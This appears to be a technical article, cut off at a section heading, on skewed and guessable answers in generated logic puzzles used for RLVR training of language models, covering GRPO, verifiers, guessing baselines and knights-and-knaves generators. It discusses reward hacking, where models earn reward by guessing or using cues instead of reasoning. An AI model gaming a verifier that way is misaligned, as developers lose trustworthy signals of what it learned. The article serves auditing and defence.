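# Skewed and guessable answers in generated logic puzzles used for reinforcement learning

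## How generated puzzles are used to train language models, and why a guess can earn reward

A puzzle generator is a program that produces random logic puzzles along with their correct answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these puzzles to train models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score is called the reward, and a program called the verifier computes it, rather than a human or a second model.

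Much of the appeal of generated puzzles is their low cost. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RLVE* that DeepMath-103K, a conventional mathematics dataset, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 hours on graphics processors to build. They instead wrote 400 generators with verifiers, each of which can keep producing problems throughout training at whatever difficulty the developer wants. The Chinese company DeepSeek also used generated puzzles to train its R1 model. The 15,000 logic questions described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) include synthetic ones such as zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from a list of clues who owns what.

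The verifier checks only the final answer, so on many generated puzzles a model can earn reward by guessing instead of reasoning.

### One puzzle through the training loop

Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library of puzzle generators. Its public gallery includes a task called ransom note, which asks whether a note can be spelled with letters cut from a magazine, using each letter at most once. Both the note and the magazine are strings of letters, and the answer is True or False. In one example, the note is `bjztzfn` and the magazine is `etjeednxndzbjmovvyckzkt`. The magazine has every letter the note needs except f, so the correct answer is False. The generator stores this answer with the puzzle.

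Next comes the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The training program samples several complete responses to the same puzzle from the policy. Each of them is a rollout. DeepSeek's prompt asks for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the final answer inside another, and Reasoning Gym's training set-up uses a similar prompt. Suppose the program samples four rollouts:

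1. The first goes through the note letter by letter, finds no f in the magazine, and answers False.
2. The second does the same but overlooks the f, and answers True.
3. The third remarks that random letters seldom match, counts nothing, and answers False.
4. The fourth remarks that the magazine is more than three times as long as the note, counts nothing, and answers True.

The verifier extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the stored one. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) writes the usual rule as $r = \mathbb{I}(a(z) = a^{\star}(x))$, where $a(z)$ is the answer in response $z$ and $a^{\star}(x)$ is the correct answer to puzzle $x$. The reward is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise, so the four rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0.

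A training algorithm now has to turn these rewards into changes to the model. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the average reward of the group as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

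$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is a signed weight. A positive one makes the rollout likelier in future and a negative one makes it rarer.

In the ransom-note group, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, +1, −1. This standard deviation divides by the group size $G$, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); dividing by $G-1$ would give advantages of ±0.87. GRPO then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in it, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The sentence in which the first rollout notices the missing f therefore gets an advantage of +1 on every token, and so does the third rollout's remark that random letters seldom match. Two other terms in the objective limit how far one update can move the policy and how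 far the policy can drift from a reference model, but neither depends on whether the reasoning was sound.

A rollout's advantage depends on how the rest of its group did. If a share $p$ of the rollouts is correct, each correct one gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question for R1. If only one of the 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of about +3.87, and the other 15 get about −0.26 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as a bias of the method that when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow. A lucky guess on a puzzle that the other 15 rollouts got wrong therefore gets almost four times the advantage of a lucky guess in an evenly split group.

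When all rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. The definition in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant to stabilise the standard deviation, which would otherwise make this zero divided by zero. Zeng and colleagues discard such puzzles and sample others until the batch is full.

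Subtracting the group mean does not correct for guessing. The mean is this policy's average score on this one puzzle, whereas the guessing baseline is the expected score, across all the puzzles the generator produces, of the best strategy that does not solve them. In the group above, the third rollout guessed and still scored above the mean.

### The verifier reads only the final answer

DeepSeek's developers deliberately based the reward solely on the correctness of the final answer. They put no constraint on the reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would narrow what the model explored. They also avoided using a trained neural network to judge the reasoning tasks, because they had seen such judges lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing what the developer wanted. A fixed rule is much harder to exploit, but it gives the first and third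 rollouts the same reward. It would also reward a rollout that miscounted the z's, concluded that one was missing, and answered False for that reason.

Most set-ups add a small reward for format, but this doesn't stop a guess from earning reward either. In Reasoning Gym's experiments, a correct answer is worth 1.0 and correct formatting 0.2. If all four rollouts place their tags correctly, each reward and the mean rise by 0.2, so the advantages don't change. A response can even earn reward without any written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt for RLVR that tells the model to give its answer with no explanation.

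*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that models take shortcuts because of this reward. Under final-answer matching, guessing a candidate and checking it always beats giving up, and an answer the model found by searching earns the same reward as one it derived. The equal reward follows from the formula, but the claim that it causes shortcuts needs an experiment, and the paper names a controlled training comparison as the natural next step.

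A single lucky guess matters little. A habit of answering False gains on every False puzzle and loses on every True one, so whether it is rewarded over thousands of puzzles depends on the answer distribution, which is how often each answer is correct across the generator's output. The generator's author controls this distribution, often without having thought about it.

### Reasoning Gym and its "large solution spaces"

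Reasoning Gym addresses the problem of guessable answers, at least in general terms. The library has over 100 generators with verifiers, in areas from algebra and arithmetic to graphs, games and formal logic. Under the paper's first two design principles, every task must allow automatic checking and have parameters that control its difficulty. The third, "Large Solution Spaces", is that tasks with a wide range of possible solutions favour general strategies over overfitting and mitigate reward hacking.

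The principle looks sound for most of the library. One task asks for the entries of a matrix in spiral order, and even a three-by-three matrix of digits requires nine numbers in the right sequence. Another asks for the orthocentre of a triangle to three decimal places, and a model is very unlikely to guess an answer such as (0.304, −1.217). The paper's experiments cover transfer between tasks and gradually rising difficulty, but they don't test the principle, because none of them varies how many answers a puzzle allows.

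The library also contains tasks that plainly break it, such as ransom note and isomorphic strings, which each have only two possible answers. Isomorphic strings asks whether one string can be turned into another by replacing each letter consistently, with no two letters replaced by the same one. Both tasks appear in the paper's list of algorithmic tasks. In the gallery's three examples of each, the answers are True, True and False for isomorphic strings and all False for ransom note. Three examples are too few to reveal much about the answer distribution or to show that it is skewed, since a fair coin would give three Falses one time in eight.

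These tasks are also used in training. Stojanovski and colleagues print a sample training configuration, whose name matches their run on algorithmic tasks, that gives isomorphic strings, a True/False task, the same weight as nine other generators. After training on algorithmic tasks, a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, went from 23.8% to 52.9% on algebra tasks that it had not trained on, and answering True doesn't explain that gain. Including a True/False task in training is therefore compatible with real gains on other tasks. But an average over a whole category of tasks doesn't show what the model learned to do on the True/False task itself.

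### Three ways for a puzzle to be guessable

The number of possible answers is only one of the things that make guessing pay.

Some puzzles have so few possible answers that a random guess sometimes earns reward, even if the generator spreads its answers evenly. Besides the True/False tasks, Reasoning Gym has one called acre, about objects that may or may not switch on a detector, where the answer is "on", "off" or "undetermined". In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must say who is which. With two people there are four possible answers, and with three, as in the library's hard setting, there are eight. DeepSeek's training data also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each.

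Other puzzles have many possible answers, but the same few are correct again and again. This can happen in Reasoning Gym's shortest-path task, which gives a grid with some blocked cells and asks for a list of moves from start to destination. The possible lists are practically endless, which satisfies the principle of large solution spaces. But whenever no route exists, the correct answer is "infeasible". How often that happens depends on how the generator fills the grid (the default setting for blocked cells is 0.4). A guesser exploits how unevenly the correct answers are distributed, which the number of possible answers doesn't measure. The unevenness can also be a setting. The sample configuration contains the line `p_solvable: 0.9` for a task on binary strings. The paper doesn't explain it, but the name suggests that someone chose to make nine in ten of the puzzles solvable.

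A puzzle's answers can also be evenly split overall while some easily read feature of the puzzle, called a cue, predicts the answer. In isomorphic strings, length is a cue. Any two one-letter strings are isomorphic, so the answer for a pair like `e` and `p`, one of the gallery's examples, is always True. Suppose the generator's author adjusts it until exactly half of all answers are True. Since the one-letter pairs are all True, more than half of the longer pairs must be False. A model that answers True for single letters and False for everything else then does better than a coin toss without comparing any letters.

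A single generator can have all of these faults, but each needs a different check. The task description gives the number of possible answers. Counting the answers to a few thousand generated puzzles shows which ones are common. Neither check reveals cues, which have to be found by trying to predict the answer from features of the puzzle.

### Guessable puzzles and broken verifiers

A bug in the verifier can also lead to undeserved reward. Zeng and colleagues' verifier for Sudoku checks that a grid obeys the rules instead of comparing it with a stored solution, since a puzzle may have several valid solutions. If such a verifier didn't check the square boxes, it would accept wrong grids. On a True/False task, a verifier that only searched the response for the word "False" would reward the answer "True or False". In both cases the model earns reward for an incorrect answer, and the fix is to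 change the verifier's code.

When a model earns reward by guessing, its answer is correct and the verifier works as its author intended. Checking a sample of rewarded answers with an independent solver can therefore help distinguish guessing from grading errors. If any of the answers are wrong, the verifier has a bug or a stored answer is wrong. If they are all right, the verifier has passed the check, but the model may still have guessed every one.

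## Measuring how much a guesser can score

A developer can estimate the guessing baseline for a puzzle generator by running a series of guessers on its puzzles, each using more information than the one before, and taking the best score. The estimate can only be too low, since someone may later find a better guesser. The two simplest guessers need only the list of correct answers, so the developer can run them before there is a model to train.

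### Five guessers

A uniform guesser picks one of the $k$ possible answers at random, with equal probability. It scores $1/k$ on average no matter how skewed the generator is, because it has a $1/k$ chance of picking the correct answer, whichever answer that is.

The constant guess always gives the commonest answer. If $P(a)$ is the share of puzzles whose correct answer is $a$, it scores

$$\max_a P(a)$$

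The frequency of the most common answer is never less than $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of possible answers. This measure also works for tasks where $k$ is practically infinite, such as finding a path through a grid, because one can still measure how often the answer is "infeasible".

The cue guess reads one cue $z$ and gives the commonest answer among puzzles with the same value of it. Its score is

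$$\sum_z P(z)\,\max_a P(a \mid z)$$

A cue can't lower the expected score, since the guesser is free to ignore it.

The isomorphic-strings task in Reasoning Gym shows how a generator might introduce a cue to the answer. The gallery prints each pair of strings with the length the program drew for it. Both True pairs are one letter shorter than the drawn length, while the False pair matches it. A plausible explanation is that the program builds a matching pair one letter short, then adds a letter that breaks the match only for False puzzles. Suppose it always does this, draws each of $m$ lengths equally often, and makes half of the answers True. Then the shortest strings are always True, the longest are always False, and those of every length in between are evenly split. A guesser who reads the length scores $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2m}$. The default lengths run from 2 to 10, so $m = 9$ and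 the guesser scores 56%. In the hard setting that Stojanovski and colleagues used to evaluate models, the lengths run from 50 to 100 and the guesser scores 51%.

Nobody can list every cue by hand, so the next guesser is a small classifier, such as logistic regression or a shallow decision tree. Its inputs are surface features $\varphi(x)$ of puzzle $x$: the length, the number of negations, the largest number, the first and last words. After training it on one set of puzzles, the auditor scores it on $n$ fresh ones:

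$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big(f(\varphi(x_i)) = a^{\star}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and $a^{\star}$ and $\mathbb{I}$ mean the same as in the reward rule. The features should come from the puzzle's text, not the metadata the generator stores with it. In the isomorphic-strings examples, the drawn length minus the actual length reveals all three answers, but a model in training never sees the drawn length. The features should also be shallow. A classifier that receives the count of every letter in a ransom note and its magazine has most of what it needs to solve the puzzle, so a high score would no longer measure guessing.

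The last guesser is a language model told to answer immediately, without reasoning. Its score is its accuracy, and it can pick up cues that nobody thought of. An untrained model doesn't know the generator's answer distribution, which a policy will learn during training, so the auditor should put some solved puzzles in the prompt or fine-tune the model on bare answers. The model may also solve easy puzzles without writing anything down. To separate this from guessing, the auditor can hide the part of the puzzle that decides the answer, for instance by replacing every letter of the magazine with a question mark. If the model still beats the constant guess, it must be using a cue. But hiding text can also remove cues, so a low score on the masked puzzles doesn't show that the original puzzles are free of them.

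### Correcting a score for chance

Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of easy and hard yes/no puzzles. The answer is yes for 80% of the easy puzzles and 20% of the hard ones. The overall count is balanced, with exactly half of the answers being yes, but a guesser who can tell easy puzzles from hard ones, perhaps by their length, can score 80% by answering yes to the easy ones and no to the hard ones.

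The chance-corrected score puts a model's accuracy on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

$$\text{chance-corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - g}{1 - g}$$

where $g$ is the guessing baseline. A model with 85% accuracy on these puzzles gets very different results depending on which guesser the auditor had thought of:

| Guess | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles | Overall | Corrected score of a model at 85% |
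|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Yes if easy, no if hard | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.25 |

If a model solves a share $s$ of the puzzles and guesses the rest as well as the baseline, with success rate $g$, its accuracy is $s + (1-s)g$. Solving this for $s$ gives the chance-corrected score, so under this assumption the score equals the share of puzzles the model solves.

A real model may not behave like that. One that solves 60% of these puzzles and leaves the rest blank has an accuracy of 60% and a corrected score of −1, even though it never guessed. The corrected score can also be too high. On balanced puzzles that ask whether a route exists, a model might answer yes when its search finds a route and no when it doesn't. If it finds 70% of the routes that exist, it gets 70% of the yes puzzles and all of the no puzzles right. Its accuracy is then 85% and its corrected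 score is 0.70, but it established the answer to only 35% of the puzzles and assumed for the rest that a failed search meant no route.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_a P(a)\,Q(a)$$

If the model is one rater and the answer key is the other, $p_o$ is the model's accuracy. $Q(a)$ is how often the model gives answer $a$, and $p_e$ is the accuracy it would have if it kept those frequencies but assigned its answers to puzzles at random. For a model that always gives the most common answer, $p_e$ equals $\max_a P(a)$, so kappa and the corrected score are both 0. For other models $p_e$ is the same or lower, so kappa is at least as high as the score corrected for the constant guess.

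Kappa doesn't correct for cues, so a guesser can score well without solving any puzzles. In the example, guessing from the difficulty gives yes half the time, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $(0.8 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6$. Computing kappa separately for easy and hard puzzles lowers the score to 0, because the strategy always gives the same answer within each level. An auditor can only do this for cues they already know about.

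### Skew from harmless-looking code

A generator's author doesn't need to make an obvious mistake to end up with a skewed answer distribution. This code produces the answer to a small circuit puzzle:

```python
bits = [random.randint(0, 1) for _ in range(10)]
terms = [bits[i] & bits[i + 1] for i in range(0, 10, 2)]
answer = int(any(terms))
```

It draws ten random bits, joins them in pairs with AND gates, and feeds the five results into an OR gate. Every bit is a fair coin flip. But each AND outputs 1 only a quarter of the time, and the OR outputs 0 only if all five ANDs do. The answer is therefore 1 with probability

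$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 76\%$$

Adding AND gates makes the puzzle harder to solve but easier to guess. The answer is 1 in 94% of puzzles with ten gates and in 99.7% with twenty. A curriculum that raises the difficulty as the model improves could therefore reward guessing at every step. Stojanovski and colleagues used such a curriculum on a word-reversal task, moving to longer words whenever performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. Under the same rule, a policy that always answers 1 would pass the five-gate level of the toy circuit, and every later level by a wider margin. Giving each AND gate three inputs instead of two lowers the share of five-gate puzzles whose answer is 1 to 49%, so a small change in the code can remove the skew at one difficulty level.

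Reasoning Gym has a task of this kind, `circuit_logic`, with 3 to 5 terms in the paper's easy setting and 10 to 20 in the hard one. It would be a mistake to assume that it shares the toy circuit's skew. One published puzzle from the task has the formula

$$(A' \oplus B \oplus A) \oplus (C' \oplus D) \oplus (E \,\&\, A \,\&\, C \,\&\, D') \oplus (F' \uparrow E \uparrow G)$$

where the prime means NOT, $\&$ is AND, $\uparrow$ is NAND (0 only when all its inputs are 1) and $\oplus$ is XOR (1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1). The last gate is an XOR. Input $B$ appears only once, with nothing but XOR gates between it and the output, so flipping $B$ always flips the answer. Over random inputs this circuit is exactly balanced. If its last gate were an OR, it would output 1 for 125 of the 128 possible inputs, or 98%.

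The answer distribution of the whole task depends on how often the generator picks each type of last gate, among other things, and a single puzzle can't reveal that. Counting answers can. The library's `create_dataset` function takes a size and a seed, as the package page by Stojanovski and colleagues shows, so the count takes a few lines:

```python
from collections import Counter
import reasoning_gym

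data = reasoning_gym.create_dataset("circuit_logic", size=10000, seed=1)
print(Counter(item["answer"] for item in data))
```

### Counting the answers of the self-reference task

Another Reasoning Gym task, `self_reference`, lists seven statements about themselves, such as "At least 2 of these 7 statements are true" and "The number of true statements is a prime number". The solver has to give the number of ways to label the statements true or false without contradiction. There are 128 possible labellings, which makes the puzzle look hard to guess.

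The answers cover a much smaller range. Every statement depends, directly or through other statements, on how many statements are true, so that number determines whether each one is true. This leaves eight cases to check, from zero true statements to seven. The cases of six and seven never work because of how the last five statements fit together. The answer is the number of cases that work, so it is between 0 and 6, and a uniform guess among those seven values scores 14%.

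A public dataset contains puzzles from this task at difficulty level 4. The first 91 have these answers:

| Correct answer | Puzzles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11% |
| 2 | 33 | 36% |
| 3 | 26 | 29% |
| 4 | 16 | 18% |
| 5 | 6 | 7% |

Always answering 2 scores 36%, about two and a half times the score from guessing uniformly. Checking the eight cases for each puzzle reproduces all 91 stored answers, so the skew doesn't come from wrong labels.

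The puzzles differ only in four numbers, one in each of the first four statements, and a guesser can also use the first two to predict the answer. Statement 1 is "At least $a$ of these 7 statements are true" and Statement 2 is "At most $b$ of these 7 statements are false". When $a$ is 4 or more and $b$ is 3 or less, both statements are false whenever three or fewer statements are true. This rules out solutions with two or three true statements and usually leaves two solutions, one with no true statements and one with a single true statement. Of the 26 puzzles with such values, 20 have the answer 2. Among the other 65, the most common answer is 3, with 25 puzzles. A guesser who answers 2 for the first group and 3 for the second gets 45 of the 91 right, or 49%.

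That figure is somewhat flattering, because the same 91 puzzles served to choose the answers and to score them.

### Choosing on one sample and scoring on another

The remedy is to split the puzzles, choosing the rule on one part and testing it on the other. In the first 46, the most common answer is 2 for puzzles that fit the description and 4 for the others, where 4 beats 3 by 13 puzzles to 12. Guessing by this rule scores 48% on those 46 puzzles but only 31% on the remaining 45, where always answering 2 scores 42%. If 3 had led by a puzzle or two in the first part, the rule would have scored 53% on the second. The cue may well be useful, but 46 puzzles are too few to determine how to use it.

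The bias grows with the number of values a cue can take. Suppose the answers are fair coin flips and an uninformative cue sorts 2,000 puzzles into 100 groups of 20. Picking the more common answer in each group scores about 59% on average on those same puzzles, but only 50% on new ones.

The two samples should come from different seeds, and even then they can overlap. In the self-reference task, each of the four numbers lies between 0 and 7, so there are at most 4,096 different puzzles with seven statements. The 91 puzzles include six pairs of duplicates, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that procedural generation ensures that no two generated instances are identical. Four of the last 45 puzzles are copies of ones among the first 46. An auditor should remove such copies before scoring a classifier, which could otherwise get credit for memorising.

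As for how many puzzles to use, a score $p$ measured on $n$ independent puzzles has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For scores near 50%, the standard error is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of puzzles. It takes about 400 puzzles to tell a score of 55% from 50%, because the gap of 5 percentage points then equals two standard errors. A guesser whose true score is 55% will still fall below the two-standard-error threshold about half the time. With 900 puzzles, the gap is three standard errors, and the same guesser will score above the two-standard-error threshold about 84% of the time. Detecting a gap half as large with the same reliability takes four times as many puzzles.

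Generating puzzles takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to stop at 400 when scoring guessers that need no language model. The number of puzzles is more of a constraint when scoring a model. In one set of experiments, Stojanovski and colleagues evaluated their trained models three times on the same 50 problems. On a True/False task, 50 puzzles give a standard error of 7 percentage points, and a coin flipper would often score anywhere from 36% to 64%. Repeating the runs averages out the randomness in the model's responses but doesn't reduce the error that comes from using only 50 puzzles.

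### Partial credit and format rewards

All the formulas so far assume that an answer earns either 1 or 0. If the verifier gives partial credit, the baseline has to be in terms of reward. The best constant guess is then the answer with the highest average reward:

$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,r(a, x)\,\big]$$

where $r(a, x)$ is the reward for giving answer $a$ to puzzle $x$. This can be far higher than the chance of being entirely right. Suppose a puzzle asks which of three people are liars, and all eight answers are equally common. A guess is fully correct one time in eight. If the verifier pays a third of a point for each person the solver gets right, the same guess earns half a point on average. The best guess under partial credit may even be one that is never fully correct, so an auditor should try compromise answers as well as common ones.

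Format rewards raise the baseline too, because a guesser can put its answer in the right tags as easily as a solver can. With Reasoning Gym's 0.2 for format and 1.0 for a correct answer, a coin flipper on a balanced True/False task earns an average of 0.7 out of 1.2. Someone who reads this off a training curve as 70% accuracy will think the model has learned something. The chance correction still works if the baseline and the maximum both include the format reward:

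$$\frac{0.2 + \text{accuracy} - 0.7}{1.2 - 0.7} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{0.5}$$

which is the ordinary corrected score again. Stojanovski and colleagues plot the total reward during training but report only accuracy in their evaluation tables, so their curves and tables are on different scales. Their sample configuration also lists a reward for length, with the same 0.2 weight as the format reward. If that reward favours short responses, a guesser may collect more of it than a solver.

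### Several attempts at one puzzle

Researchers often let a model try each puzzle $k$ times and count it as solved if any attempt is correct. This measure, pass@k, inflates guessing enormously when there are few possible answers. A guesser with a chance $g$ of being right on each independent attempt passes with probability

$$1 - (1 - g)^k$$

For a coin flipper on a yes/no puzzle with four attempts, this is $1 - (1/2)^4$, or 94%. Uniform guesses at larger answer sets start lower but catch up as attempts accumulate:

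| Possible answers | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 94% | above 99.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 68% | 99% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 41% | 88% |

The best guessing strategy for one attempt is not the best for several. If 80% of the answers are yes, always answering yes scores 80% with any number of attempts, because every attempt gives the same answer. A guesser who randomly answers yes 61% of the time gets at least one of four attempts right on 95% of the puzzles. A policy can therefore improve its pass@4 by varying its answers more, without learning to solve any new puzzles. It can also lose pass@4 while its single-attempt accuracy rises, if it settles on a constant guess.

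The chance correction also works for pass@4, but a coin flipper already scores 94%, which leaves little room above chance. A model with a pass@4 of 95% has a corrected score of 0.2, and one with 97% has a corrected score of about 0.5. For yes/no puzzles it is better to average accuracy over the attempts, which keeps the coin flipper at 50%. A results table may not show clearly which measure was used. Stojanovski and colleagues label theirs "Acc@3", which could mean the average of three runs or the best of three. They describe three independent runs, which suggests the average. On a balanced True/False task, a coin flipper would score 50% if it is the average and 87.5% if it is the best of three.

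## Knights and knaves: which answers the generator favours

A knights-and-knaves puzzle with $N$ people has $2^N$ possible answers, since each person is either a truthful knight or a lying knave. If a generator spread its answers evenly, guessing would solve 25% of two-person puzzles and 0.4% of eight-person ones. The actual spread depends on which statements the generator allows and on a filter that discards puzzles without exactly one solution.

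Each person says one sentence. Let $B_i$ mean that person $i$ is a knight, and let $S_i$ be what they say. A person is a knight exactly when their sentence is true, so a solution is any assignment of roles that satisfies this formula, where the large wedge means that the condition must hold for every person at once:

$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{N} \left(B_i \Leftrightarrow S_i\right)$$

In one puzzle from *training knight knave 2*, a public set of two-person puzzles from Reasoning Gym, the knights are called sages and the knaves fools. Zoey says that Riley is a fool, and Riley says that Zoey is a sage or Riley is a sage. If both were sages, Zoey's sentence would be false, but sages always tell the truth. If both were fools, Zoey's sentence would be true, but fools always lie. If only Zoey were a sage, Riley would be a fool telling the truth. The only answer that fits both sentences is that Zoey is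 a fool and Riley is a sage.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented generator for these puzzles, built to study how far models memorise them. Logic-RL, a later reinforcement-learning run, trained a model on puzzles of this kind. The generator draws a random sentence for each person. A sentence is either a plain claim that someone is a knight or a knave, or a compound built from smaller sentences with "not", "and", "or", "if … then" or "if and only if". Two settings limit the depth and width of compounds. Both default to 2, so a compound joins at most two plain claims. A solver then tries all $2^N$ ways of labelling the $N$ people as knights or knaves, and the generator keeps the puzzle only if exactly one of them makes every knight's sentence true and every knave's sentence false. In a trial of 100,000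 random eight-person puzzles, about 30% passed.

The filter removes puzzles with more than one solution, because they have no single correct answer to store, but it can also skew the answers badly.

### A two-person generator worked by hand

Suppose there are two speakers, and each says one of six sentences, chosen at random:

- the other is a knight
- the other is a knave
- both of us are knights
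- at least one of us is a knave
- both of us are knaves
- at least one of us is a knight

This gives 36 puzzles. Before the filter, the four possible answers are equally common. Each is a solution to 9 of the 36 puzzles, so a puzzle has one solution on average. But 12 puzzles have no solution and 10 have more than one, which leaves 14 that pass the filter. The table gives the answers to these 14, with K for knight, N for knave and the first speaker's role first. The rows are the first speaker's sentence and the columns are the second speaker's.

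| | Other is K | Other is N | Both K | At least one N | Both N | At least one K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other is K** | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Other is N** | – | – | KN | NK | KN | NK |
| **Both K** | – | NK | – | NK | – | – |
| **At least one N** | – | KN | KN | – | KN | – |
| **Both N** | – | NK | – | NK | – | NK |
| **At least one K** | – | KN | – | – | KN | – |

Seven answers are knight-knave, seven are knave-knight, and none has two people of the same kind. The constant guess therefore scores 50%, not 25%.

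A guesser who reads only the first speaker's sentence does much better. Within each of the last four rows of the table, every surviving puzzle has the same answer, so the guesser gets all 10 of those right. The puzzles that begin with "The other is a knave" are split evenly between two answers, so the guesser gets 2 of 4. No puzzle that begins with "The other is a knight" survives the filter. The total is 12 of 14, or 86%. A model with 90% accuracy on these puzzles has a chance-corrected score of 0.87 if the auditor assumes a baseline of 25%, but 0.30 if the baseline is this guesser's 86%.

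### Why two of a kind never survive

Everyone could be a knight, or everyone could be a knave, and each of the six sentences is true in one of these cases and false in the other. For example, "both of us are knights" is true if everyone is a knight and false if everyone is a knave, while "at least one of us is a knave" is false in the first case and true in the second.

If a sentence is true when all are knights and false when all are knaves, a speaker could say it in either case. If the reverse is true, a speaker could say it in neither. A puzzle made only of these two kinds of sentence therefore either allows both cases or rules out both. All-knights can then be a solution only if all-knaves is one too, and the filter discards puzzles with more than one solution. No such puzzle that passes the filter has all-knights as its answer, however many people are in it.

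A plain claim says only that a named person is a knight or a knave. No puzzle built only from plain claims can pass the filter, however many people it has. Reversing everyone's role in any solution changes the truth value of every sentence and the honesty of every speaker, so the reversed assignment is a second solution.

An author who doesn't want to do this by hand can enumerate the puzzles:

```python
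from itertools import product
from collections import Counter

sentences = [                           # True means knight
    lambda me, you: you,                # the other is a knight
    lambda me, you: not you,            # the other is a knave
    lambda me, you: me and you,         # both are knights
    lambda me, you: not (me and you),   # at least one is a knave
    lambda me, you: not (me or you),    # both are knaves
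    lambda me, you: me or you,          # at least one is a knight
]
count = Counter()
for s, t in product(sentences, repeat=2):
    fits = [(a, b) for a, b in product([True, False], repeat=2)
            if a == s(a, b) and b == t(b, a)]
    if len(fits) == 1:
        count[fits[0]] += 1
print(count)
```

Adding a seventh sentence, "we are the same kind" (`me == you`), breaks the pattern, because it is true both when all are knights and when all are knaves. With it, 23 of the 49 puzzles pass. Nine have the answer knight-knave, nine have knave-knight and five have two knights. There are still none with two knaves, because the new sentence would then be true and a knave couldn't say it. Always guessing the same answer is now right at most 39% of the time, but reading the first speaker's sentence still gives the right answer for 18 of the 23, or 78%.

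For two knaves to be the only answer, at least one speaker must say something that is false both when the two are knaves and when they are knights, such as "we are different kinds". With that as the eighth sentence, the counts are 12 knight-knave, 12 knave-knight, 5 with two knights and 5 with two knaves. The generator can now produce every answer, though it still favours mixed pairs by more than two to one.

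### What the published generator does with two people

Xie and colleagues' generator has a far richer vocabulary than the toy one, and for two people it is still small enough to enumerate. Their appendix says that the program samples each statement type uniformly, and that it redraws invalid sentences such as "I am lying" and uninteresting ones such as an "and" with two identical halves. Suppose there are six equally likely types (a plain claim and the five kinds of compound), that no speaker's sentence contains the claim that they themselves are lying, and that the two halves of a compound always differ. Then 41% of random two-person puzzles have exactly one solution, and their answers are distributed like this:

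| Answer | Toy generator, six sentences | Published generator |
|---|---|---|
| Both knights | 0% | 25.8% |
| Knight, knave | 50% | 25.0% |
| Knave, knight | 50% | 25.0% |
| Both knaves | 0% | 24.1% |

The skew is almost gone. The richer grammar includes many sentences that are true in both uniform cases or false in both, and the two kinds happen to nearly balance.

A small sample of public puzzles is consistent with this. The first 18 in *training knight knave 2*, which have the same limits of 2 on depth and width, have 3 answers with two knights, 4 knight-knave, 7 knave-knight and 4 with two knaves. Another 18, from a public set in Xie and colleagues' format, have 3, 5, 5 and 5 in the same order. The totals are 6, 9, 12 and 9, while an even spread would give 9 of each, with a standard error of 2.6. In 15 of the 36 answers, both people are of the same kind, which the toy generator would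 never produce.

When the answers are evenly distributed, always giving the same one scores 25%, but under the same assumptions, picking the likeliest answer from the first speaker's sentence alone scores 53%. Whether this counts as guessing is partly a matter of taste, because most sentences do narrow down the answer and a solver would start from the same information. But this method doesn't involve combining two sentences, which is the reasoning the puzzle is meant to train.

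Some sentences reveal the speaker's role on their own. In one of the public puzzles, Ethan says that Noah is a fool and Noah is a sage. That is a contradiction, so Ethan is a fool whatever anyone else says. Other speakers say something that can't be false, such as "David is a hero or David is a villain", and must be truthful. Under the enumeration's assumptions, 31% of random two-person puzzles have at least one such speaker, compared with 43% of those that pass the filter. The filter favours these puzzles because a speaker whose role is certain makes a single solution more likely. The 36 public puzzles contain 14 such speakers. An author who wants fewer could redraw their sentences, just as the program already redraws identical halves.

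Xie and colleagues use random names and sentence templates, and Reasoning Gym also varies the words for knight and knave. This helps reduce cues in the wording but doesn't affect contradictions or the answer distribution, because the program determines both before it writes any English.

### The tilt towards knights in larger puzzles

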